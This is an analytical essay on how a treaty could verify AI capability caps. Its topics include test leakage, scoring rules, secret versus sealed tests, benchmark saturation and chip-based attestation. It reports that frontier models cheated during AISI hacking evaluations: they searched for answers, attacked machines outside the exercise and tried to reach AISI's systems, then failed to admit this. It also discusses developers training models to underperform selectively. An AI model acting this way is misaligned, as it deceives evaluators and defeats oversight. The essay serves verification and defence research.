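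A state that has broken the limit can use the same arithmetic as an excuse. If its model can solve 70.5% of new questions, the state can blame the leak and say the true figure is 60%. It could prepare the excuse in advance by posting the questions online and letting its own data collectors find them. A treaty that cancelled any result from a leaked test would reward states for leaking the questions.

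Knowing the questions in advance also makes it easier for a developer to have its model underperform selectively. Suppose a model can solve 75% of new questions, but 30% of the test has leaked and the developer has trained the model to answer only 40% of the leaked questions correctly. The model would score 64.5%, which keeps the state just inside the limit and is less conspicuous than failing every leaked question.

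| Model | Unseen questions solved | Leaked questions solved | Score with 30% leaked | Score on a fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, has learned leaked answers | 60% | 95% | 70.5% | 60% |
| Over the limit, no help from the leak | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Over the limit, trained to miss leaked questions | 75% | 40% | 64.5% | 75% |

On the leaked test, the inspector wrongly accuses the first state, rightly accuses the second and clears the third. A fresh test of equal difficulty gives the correct result for all three. The treaty could therefore define the cap by performance on unseen questions and let a contested score stand unless a fresh test overturns it, so that a state would gain nothing by contaminating its own model.

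The fresh test needs many questions. If a model scores 60% on 200 questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so its true ability could still be above 65%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 questions.

### Cheating during a test

A model can also reach an answer by breaking the rules during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it gives the model a shortcut to the goal and is either outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

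AISI had an AI monitor read the record of every run of its hacking exercises, in which models search for a secret string. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often the five models tried to cheat without being prompted to, based on 475 runs each. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too big to put down to chance, but models with neighbouring rates are too close to rank. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks that a developer's training methods matter more.

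These figures count attempts, and they are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking computers that were not part of the exercise. One exercise was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

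When asked afterwards, the models did not always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable as evidence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of them in 40% of cases.

Models may succeed at cheating much less often than they try. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes finding the solution in a place the model should not use from exploiting a gap in the automatic marking. Its AI testing centre found that in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the model succeeded by looking up the answer online. The effect can be larger on other tests. In one that NIST cites, blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks cut a model's performance by about 15%.

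Inspectors are more likely to settle a dispute about cheating than one about contamination, because cheating requires actions that appear in the record of the run, which both governments can read. AISI's staff review these records by hand before publishing a capability result, and to their knowledge cheating has not inflated any published result. Inspectors could also include a few exercises they know to be impossible. If a model "solves" one, there is a gap in the rules or the marking.

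Some models will take actions far outside a test to get a result. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how a test was scored.

### One model, three estimates

Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

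| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a treaty capped the time horizon at a 40-hour working week, the model would comply with the cap under the first rule but exceed it under the other two.

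None of the rules for scoring attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR's usual rule lowers a model's score when it cheats, which is sensible when the developer wants a high score because it discourages cheating. Under a capability cap, a state may want a low score, so the same rule rewards cheating. METR believes that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. A developer could therefore encourage cheating to lower the score, and the result would look like a model trying too hard to succeed rather than deliberate underperformance.

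The best remedy is to close the gap that the model exploited and rerun the task until the model makes an attempt without cheating. If that fails, the inspector should report the result under each scoring rule and treat the score as unresolved. A treaty that caps hacking ability should also require inspectors to record when a model breaks out of its test environment. The model has failed the exercise, but it has also hacked a computer, which is the more important result.

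METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend in AI and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. A treaty inspector could not rely on scores supplied by the developer.

### Published tests and secret tests

Publishing a test lets the accused state check the questions, the marking and the result, but it also lets every developer train on the questions. Keeping the test secret protects the questions, but the accused state then has to trust whoever wrote them. It may have good reason to hesitate, since about 82 flawed problems remained in SWE-bench Verified after three experts had reviewed every problem.

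The United States has chosen to keep its own tests secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which orders a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

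In early August the White House decided not to publish the framework that puts this into practice. Only participating companies will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among those that attended a meeting to review it. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models the framework covered. Even the companies at the meeting may not have learned exactly which models it covers, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term.

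The campaign group Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September to obtain the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government refused to release it on 30 October, citing possible grave damage to national security, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of withheld records, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

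There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a published one would soon leak into training data. These reasons apply much less to the definitions. Londoño's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) argues for withholding only what would help an attacker and publishing the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-contracted research centres act as independent assessors.

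The American framework is voluntary, and a company that disagrees with its designation loses little. Under a treaty, the same arrangement would let one government accuse another based on a test the other had never seen. China would be unlikely to accept a finding from a classified NSA benchmark, and the United States would be equally unlikely to accept one from a Chinese benchmark. The United States won't publish the rules for using its best tests, which suggests it would be reluctant to show a rival the tests themselves.

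### Fresh, sealed and jointly written tests

A treaty could publish the cap, the subjects, the testing budget and the marking rules, and keep only the questions secret. It would still need a way for an accused party to check the questions without seeing them in advance.

The best way to deal with leaks is to write new questions. If the inspected party hands over a fixed copy of its model before anyone writes the questions, the model cannot have trained on them. This is expensive, and OpenAI describes private tests written by experts as resource-intensive, but AI can help write the questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three leading models by hiding part of each newly generated problem and asking them to fill it in. The models filled in the missing part correctly much less often than they did on existing benchmarks, as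 one would expect if they had not memorised the new problems.

New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would in effect move the cap. An accusing state that wrote the test would benefit from easy questions, because they raise the other side's score. The two governments could guard against this by running the same older model, whose files they both hold, on every new test. If its score rises from 40% to 55%, the new test is too easy.

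Sealing a test protects it until the inspector uses it. The inspector writes the questions and answers and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. After the test, the inspector shows the questions to the accused, who can confirm that they match the fingerprint and then check the marking. This largely resolves the conflict between secrecy and checking, but the questions can't be used again. *M-GATE* (2026), the paper behind a translation benchmark, instead keeps its test set private permanently, which makes its results harder for other researchers to reproduce. Reproducibility is harder to give up under a treaty, but inspectors couldn't always reveal the questions afterward either, since some would be about making biological weapons.

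A cryptographic technique called cut-and-choose would let the inspected party check a test for faults before taking it. The inspector seals 1,000 questions. The inspected party picks 200 at random, opens them and looks for faults, and the inspector draws the real test from the other 800. If 16% of the questions were faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, the sample would contain about 33 bad ones. If the sample contains none, the inspected party can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the whole set are faulty. The sample would also show the inspected party what kind of questions to expect, but the treaty would reveal most of that anyway.

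A test written jointly by two governments is less fair than it sounds, because the inspected party already knows the half it wrote. Under a 65% cap, a model that can solve 80% of new questions could pass by getting only half of its own side's questions right. A safer arrangement would be for the governments to agree on the rules and some sample questions, and let a body that neither controls write the real ones, though that body's staff would then be an obvious target for both countries' spies.

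All these remedies depend on a large supply of new questions. Producing them is feasible for short mathematics or programming problems but much harder for long hacking exercises, where each task may need its own simulated network. AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks would give a margin of error of about 11 points on a score of 60%. A treaty that required more precision and retired its questions after each use would need several hundred new hacking tasks for every inspection.

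## When benchmarks run out of range

Several hundred new questions would not help an inspector much if every leading model could answer nearly all of them. One model might score 96% and another 97%, and nobody could tell whether the second was slightly or far more capable. A treaty that caps capability needs a test that can distinguish between models near the cap for as long as the treaty lasts.

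An effective treaty would slow saturation. If it capped scores on some test at 50% and every state complied, no model would get near 100% and the test would remain useful. But the ability governments fear may be too advanced for any existing test to measure, or models may pass the agreed level while diplomats are still drafting the treaty.

### How a test loses precision

Percentages are a poor measure of ability near the top of the range. A gain of 1.5 percentage points halves the number of mistakes if the score starts at 97%, but barely reduces it if the score starts at 50%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% is 0 on this scale, and 97% is about 3.5.

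If a model scores p on a test of n independent questions, the standard error of its log-odds (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). On a 500-question test, that is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and about 0.26 at 97%. The standard error in percentage points falls from 2.2 to 0.8, which makes a score near the top look like a more precise measure of ability than it is. If an inspector measures 97%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to 98%, or from one mistake in 20 questions to one in 55. It would take about 4,300 questions to measure ability at 97% as precisely as 500 questions do at 50%.

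Precision falls just as much at the bottom of the scale, where a score of 3% also has an error of 0.26, so an extremely hard test with a limit just above zero would be no better.

Errors in the answer key also lower the highest score a model can reach, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. A treaty limit of 96% on that test would miss this model, though it might catch a weaker one that had memorised the faulty key.

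### How quickly tests run out

When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools, so part of the rise may reflect a better testing setup. In log-odds, the best score rose from −2.4 to 1.1 in 22 months. At that pace, a model would reach 97% about 15 months later.

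The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, which made the exam, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in an October 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Better questions make the score more trustworthy, but the new version leaves little more room for scores to rise than the original.

Suppose negotiators had chosen the exam in January 2025 and set a cap of 50%, about six times the best score at the time. If they had taken two years to finish the treaty, at least one leading model would have exceeded the cap before anyone signed. They would then have had to ban a model already on sale, exempt it, or raise the cap.

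### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is an attempt at a scale that outlives any single test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, so that a harder one can take over where an easier one stops separating models. Ho and colleagues describe the method. They give each model an ability A, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assume that

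score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate ability at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. A computer finds the values of ability (A), difficulty (D) and slope (s) that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models connect those tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

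The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they chose the assumption for simplicity. The method's predictions are good on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

The version of the index a treaty uses would matter a great deal in a dispute. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On the software engineering version, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A cap of 165 on the overall index would ban Astra and allow Fable 5.1, while the same cap on the software version would do the opposite. Before agreeing to either version, each government would know which one favored its own developers.

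Scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, three points more than Lee does. A different testing setup might explain the difference, but Epoch AI also keeps updating the data behind the index, so a model's score can change even when the model has not. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

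Governments could deal with most of this by writing the list of benchmarks, the weights and the fitting program into the treaty. The calculation takes seconds and the original code is public, so both sides could check the arithmetic. But a frozen index would eventually saturate like any other test. If the parties kept adding benchmarks instead, each addition could push somebody's model over the limit.

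An index might be more useful as an alarm. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months. It also indicated an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so an alarm would be enough to justify questioning a rival but not accusing it.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Time horizons have a unit that a diplomat can understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, with an estimate of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

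log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t),

where t is the human time. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero.

A treaty would have to name one success rate, because the choice makes a large difference to the horizon. If b is 0.6, a model with a horizon of 10 hours at a 50% success rate has a horizon of about 2 hours at 80% and about 127 hours at 10%. METR publishes the 50% and 80% figures, but an attacker who can keep trying may care more about the 10% figure.

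The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Human time predicted difficulty well across the whole set, but hardly at all among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also cite a METR experiment on understanding video, in which human time was a poor guide to what models could do. Negotiators therefore could not assume that a method that works for software would also work for biology.

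An accused state would probably attack the human completion times first. If the people METR hired were slower than a typical expert, every horizon would be too long. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 hours or 28. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

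The speed at which horizons double was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for forecasters, who care about the trend, but it doesn't help an inspector who has to say whether a particular model is above or below a line. A treaty could settle the argument in advance by listing an official human time for each task, even if some of the times were wrong. The parties would have to agree on new times whenever they added tasks.

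They would need to add tasks soon, because time horizons also run out of range. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the width of the interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. That result could not have shown whether the model complied with a 40-hour cap. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable. Cheating adds further uncertainty.

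Repeating the same tasks would not help much. In METR's data, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. An inspector who ran ten tasks a hundred times each would learn a lot about those tasks but little about the model's general capability.

### METR's November 2026 update

In METR's next set of results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth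 of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth in a year. If that continued, a test set whose longest tasks took one working week in late 2026 would need tasks of ten weeks a year later and about two working years the year after. Timing people on such tasks would be slow but possible. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks lasting 160 hours would take 64,000 hours, or roughly 32 people working for a year. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the time a task takes people will still track its difficulty for AI when tasks are much longer than the present ones.

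Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these can still measure plenty of improvement, but their results depend on the markers' opinions. American and Chinese referees might well disagree about whether a research proposal was useful, and each would suspect the other of marking to suit its government.

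Governments want tests with answers that anyone can check, because those would hold up best in a dispute. But developers can also raise scores fastest on such tests, because reinforcement learning depends on recognising success. This difficulty may be unavoidable for a capability cap.

### The gap between a high score and a dangerous model

A test can stop being reassuring long before it saturates. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which people with doctorates scored about 38%. Models overtook them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than they had, or roughly 61%. The test could still measure further improvement, but its results no longer supported the argument that models knew too little biology to help with a weapon.

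The high score did not show that the models could help, either. UK AISI found that models up to October 2025 struggled to design plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. For example, they would join the pieces in the wrong order. In a more worrying AISI experiment, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If a treaty had capped models' biological knowledge at the level of a human expert, both sides would have been in breach for years and would still disagree about whether the models were dangerous.

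Scores can exaggerate practical ability in other fields too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two were at the top of Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares time horizons estimated from the index with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A government accused over a benchmark result could cite such comparisons in its defence. The defence would be weaker if the accusation concerned hacking ability, because success at hacking is easy to recognise.

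Tests can get closer to the danger by measuring what people can do with a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of task has no maximum score, so it should run out of range later than a set of questions. But the pilot covered a single task, and the result depends on the participants. In a treaty inspection, a state that supplied its own engineers could tell them to work slowly.

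### Replacing a test during a treaty's life

METR has had to enlarge its original set of tasks twice since March 2025, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. This is good practice for a research group, but under a treaty a correction like that could immediately make a legal model illegal. The government that owned the model would want to know who had checked the new calculation.

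Each time the governments replace a benchmark, they have to find the equivalent cap on the new test. A limit of 60% on the old test might correspond to 20% or 35% on a harder one, and the questions alone don't determine which. Running older models on both tests gives an answer, but only if those models are close to the limit. A model that scores 3% on the new test gives almost no information about which score there matches 60% on the old one. The governments would therefore need to share models just below the cap, which are the most capable ones the treaty allows and the ones each would least like to give its rival.

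Testing above the cap would be harder still. If every state complies, there will be no models above the cap to use in measuring how difficult a test is. Ho and colleagues had a mild form of this problem, and probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. People can attempt the questions instead. This is the main advantage of time horizons here, since METR can time a person on a task before any model can do it. This doesn't work for abilities that people don't have.

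Negotiators could avoid fixing a number by naming a reference model and forbidding anything more capable. PauseAI's proposal to regulate models expected to exceed GPT-4 is close to this. Inspectors would run the reference model and the new one on whatever test currently separated them, with the same tools and budget. A close result would still be hard to judge. If both models scored around 50% on 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points. The parties would also have to decide how to treat a model that was better at hacking but worse at biology. Better tools would also improve the reference model, so the treaty would gradually allow more dangerous systems without anyone voting to raise the limit.

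If the parties can't agree on a replacement test, what happens next depends on the treaty's default rule. If the old test stays in force until both governments accept a new one, a state whose models have reached the top of the old test can block every proposal and keep building, even though inspectors can no longer tell how capable its models are. If development above the old test's range has to stop until there is an agreement, both sides have a reason to settle, but a state that is behind could refuse in order to hold back the leader.

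## Testing the right model without exposing secrets

Even a fresh test with plenty of range measures only the model running during the inspection. Suppose the limit on hacking tasks is again 20%, and a state has one model that solves 12% and another that solves 70%. The state could declare the stronger model but load the weaker one for the inspection, or declare only the weaker one and keep the other secret. Either way the inspector measures 12%, and more elicitation won't help much because the tested model really is weak.

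Technology can do much to prevent a state from submitting a different model for testing than the one it uses, since the inspector only has to show that the two are the same. It can do very little to prevent a state from hiding another model, because testing one model doesn't show whether another exists.

Confirming that the tested model is the one in use is difficult even when everyone cooperates. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal for independent testing of commercial models, would have companies submit a model at least a week before release, but concedes that checking it against the released version is "itself a nontrivial problem". In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart examined the case of hostile governments. They want the inspector to have the right model, both sides to keep their secrets, and the test to measure what it is supposed to. They consider the first two mostly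 narrow engineering problems and the third a long scientific effort.

### Matching fingerprints

A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. An inspector can take a cryptographic fingerprint of both, just as a treaty body could fingerprint a sealed test. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights, so a state can share the fingerprint without revealing the model. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the fingerprints from training, testing and everyday use. If all three match, the inspector has tested the right model.

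A dishonest state could program its computers to report one model's fingerprint while running another. Scher and Thiergart would therefore take the fingerprints inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and can prove which code and model it ran. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the proof works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
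2. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control. The chip signs the full list.
3. The inspector supplies a random number that must appear in the signed report, which prevents the state from replaying an old one.
4. The inspector compares every fingerprint with the expected value and sends in the test questions only if they all match.

The expected values come from software whose source code is public, so either government can build it independently and check that it gets the same fingerprint. The exception is the lowest layers, whose code chip makers keep secret.

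Matching the tested model to its training is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training and comparing the fingerprint of the resulting weights with that of the model in use. Tiny rounding differences would spoil the match, so the re-run would have to reproduce every weight exactly. Developers also save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An early checkpoint does come from the declared training run but is weaker than the final model, so the inspector would also need proof of where the run ended.

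Fingerprints show only whether two files are identical. If a developer compresses a model or fixes a fault after the test, the new fingerprint will be completely different. Scher and Thiergart propose secure audit trails, tamper-resistant records of every change to a model, which could show that two models differ by only a few changes. This would help with ordinary updates, but the number of changes is a poor guide to capability. A little extra training can unlock a password-locked model, so a treaty that allowed small changes without a new test would allow that training too.

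### Designs that rely less on the chip

Inspectors could attend the test in person, which Scher and Thiergart rate as the quickest improvement on letting developers report their own results. The inspectors would need to follow the model from storage to the chips that run it, because they can't tell which model is producing the answers just by watching them appear. But the closer they get to the weights and code, the more they could steal. For the related task of checking what a data centre's chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country.

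If the developer sells access to the model, inspectors can also repeat the test through the public service and compare the results. They would have to use ordinary customer accounts, or the developer could direct their questions to a weaker model. Some differences will be innocent, because public versions often refuse dangerous requests that a version prepared for testers would attempt. The method works best against a developer that shows inspectors a weak model and sells customers a strong one, but inspectors can't use it to check a model the state keeps for its own use.

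In the last design, partial re-running, the developer reports its own test results and a verifier repeats a random selection. If a developer has falsified 10 of 100 results and the verifier repeats 20, the chance of catching at least one is about 90%. But if the developer tested a weak model and reported its results truthfully, every repeat will match the report. The verifier would also need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

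The table gives their estimates for designs they rated, together with their main reservations.

| Design | Feasibility | Time needed | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its own results | High | Under 1 year | Gives very little confidence alone |
| Inspectors attend the test | High | Under 1 year | Hard to balance access against security |
| Matching fingerprints in a trusted execution environment | Medium | 1–4 years | Existing chips may not be secure enough |
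| Proof of sufficient elicitation | Medium | 1–5 years | May be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. The rating for proof of elicitation is the hardest to use, because such a proof may be impossible for the systems a capability cap is meant to prevent.

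### Progress since 2024

When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the protection on NVIDIA's H100, then a leading AI chip, worked only for jobs that fitted on one chip, which excluded the largest models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the weights alone would need 13 chips. NVIDIA has since extended the protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between chips, so the model and the questions stay protected as they move between them.

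In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried the method with Anthropic and AISI, but only on public stand-ins (the old model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset). *Attestable Audits* (2025) then applied trusted execution environments to safety benchmarks. In August 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside bodies, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on questions Google could not see. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that until then, either the tester had to give the developer the questions or the developer had to give the tester the weights.

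In the pilot, both sides sent their secrets into a protected environment on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Each had to approve the other's code before anything ran. Trask and colleagues also devised a way for one side to hide part of its code. The software checks that the hidden part uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out, so the other side can approve code it has not read.

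The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Some of Google's code used proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not exactly reproduce the environment's operating system. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what was running, so the company under test was helping to vouch for the test. AVERI accepted these gaps because it had little reason to think Google was trying to deceive it, but a treaty inspector could not accept them.

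Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5%, so computing overhead is not the obstacle. They found that legal agreements and code review took up most of the effort. Governments are interested in the method, and the *Announcement* from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, describes a research agreement with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

The pilot also ran a simpler test than a capability cap would require. The testers checked whether the model would produce harmful content, and they could prepare every question in advance. A hacking test needs tools and a simulated network, which would have to run inside the protected environment under code that both governments had approved.

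### When the inspected party owns the building

Engineers designed trusted execution environments for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. Their guarantee holds, according to Trask and colleagues, as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the customer. In a treaty inspection, the inspected state would take the place of the cloud company. It would own the chips and could spend months examining them unsupervised in a laboratory.

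*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of NVIDIA's system, lists sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, as outside the threats the system is built to resist. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove various properties of large models, also excludes physical attacks, including swapping one processor for another. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not hold out against a well-resourced state, and MIRI repeats the warning in its 2026 summary of their report. They were even more concerned that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security, and they thought that if existing chips had flaws nobody could repair, fixing the problem could take several years.

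If the inspected state extracts a chip's signing key, it can sign a false report that the declared model is running, which would undermine every certificate that relied on that chip. An attack that reads the protected memory would do less damage, because it would reveal the inspector's questions and spoil only one test.

Both countries would also have to trust the chip manufacturer. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, whose chips these systems use, are all American. China would have to believe that Washington could not get one of them to certify a false chip, and would worry about hidden weaknesses that might expose its own models. The United States would have the same doubts about chips designed in China. A treaty could require each inspection to run on both countries' chips and accept the results only if they matched, but no one has tried this.

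The state hosting the test can also switch it off, and none of these systems prevents that. A state that expected a bad result might stage a power cut. The treaty should count an interrupted test as unfinished and require another soon afterwards, on a machine in a different place if necessary.

### What the inspector needs and the rival protects

Even with a perfectly secure chip, developers and testers would still have conflicting interests over access to the model. Training on demonstrations, the best method known for recovering a hidden ability, requires the weights and permission to change them. But a rival who stole a copy of the weights would have the whole model without paying to train it. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside tester the weights of a leading proprietary model so that the tester could keep a benchmark secret. If friendly companies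 and testers have not done this, rival governments are unlikely to.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier. This is a reasonable request to make of a company that wants its model checked, but between the United States and China, granting it would give a foreign official most of what a spy would want.

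Daley explains why this conflict persists, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access that reassures one state can also reveal the other's vulnerabilities. Fear of spying leads the inspected state to restrict access. The restrictions leave the inspector less certain, so domestic political pressure leads its government to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Software that is better at finding violations may not help, because it is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. The inspected state must also consider what a rival might learn from stored records using the AI available ten years later.

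Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. An inspection should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers the approach unproven against a state.

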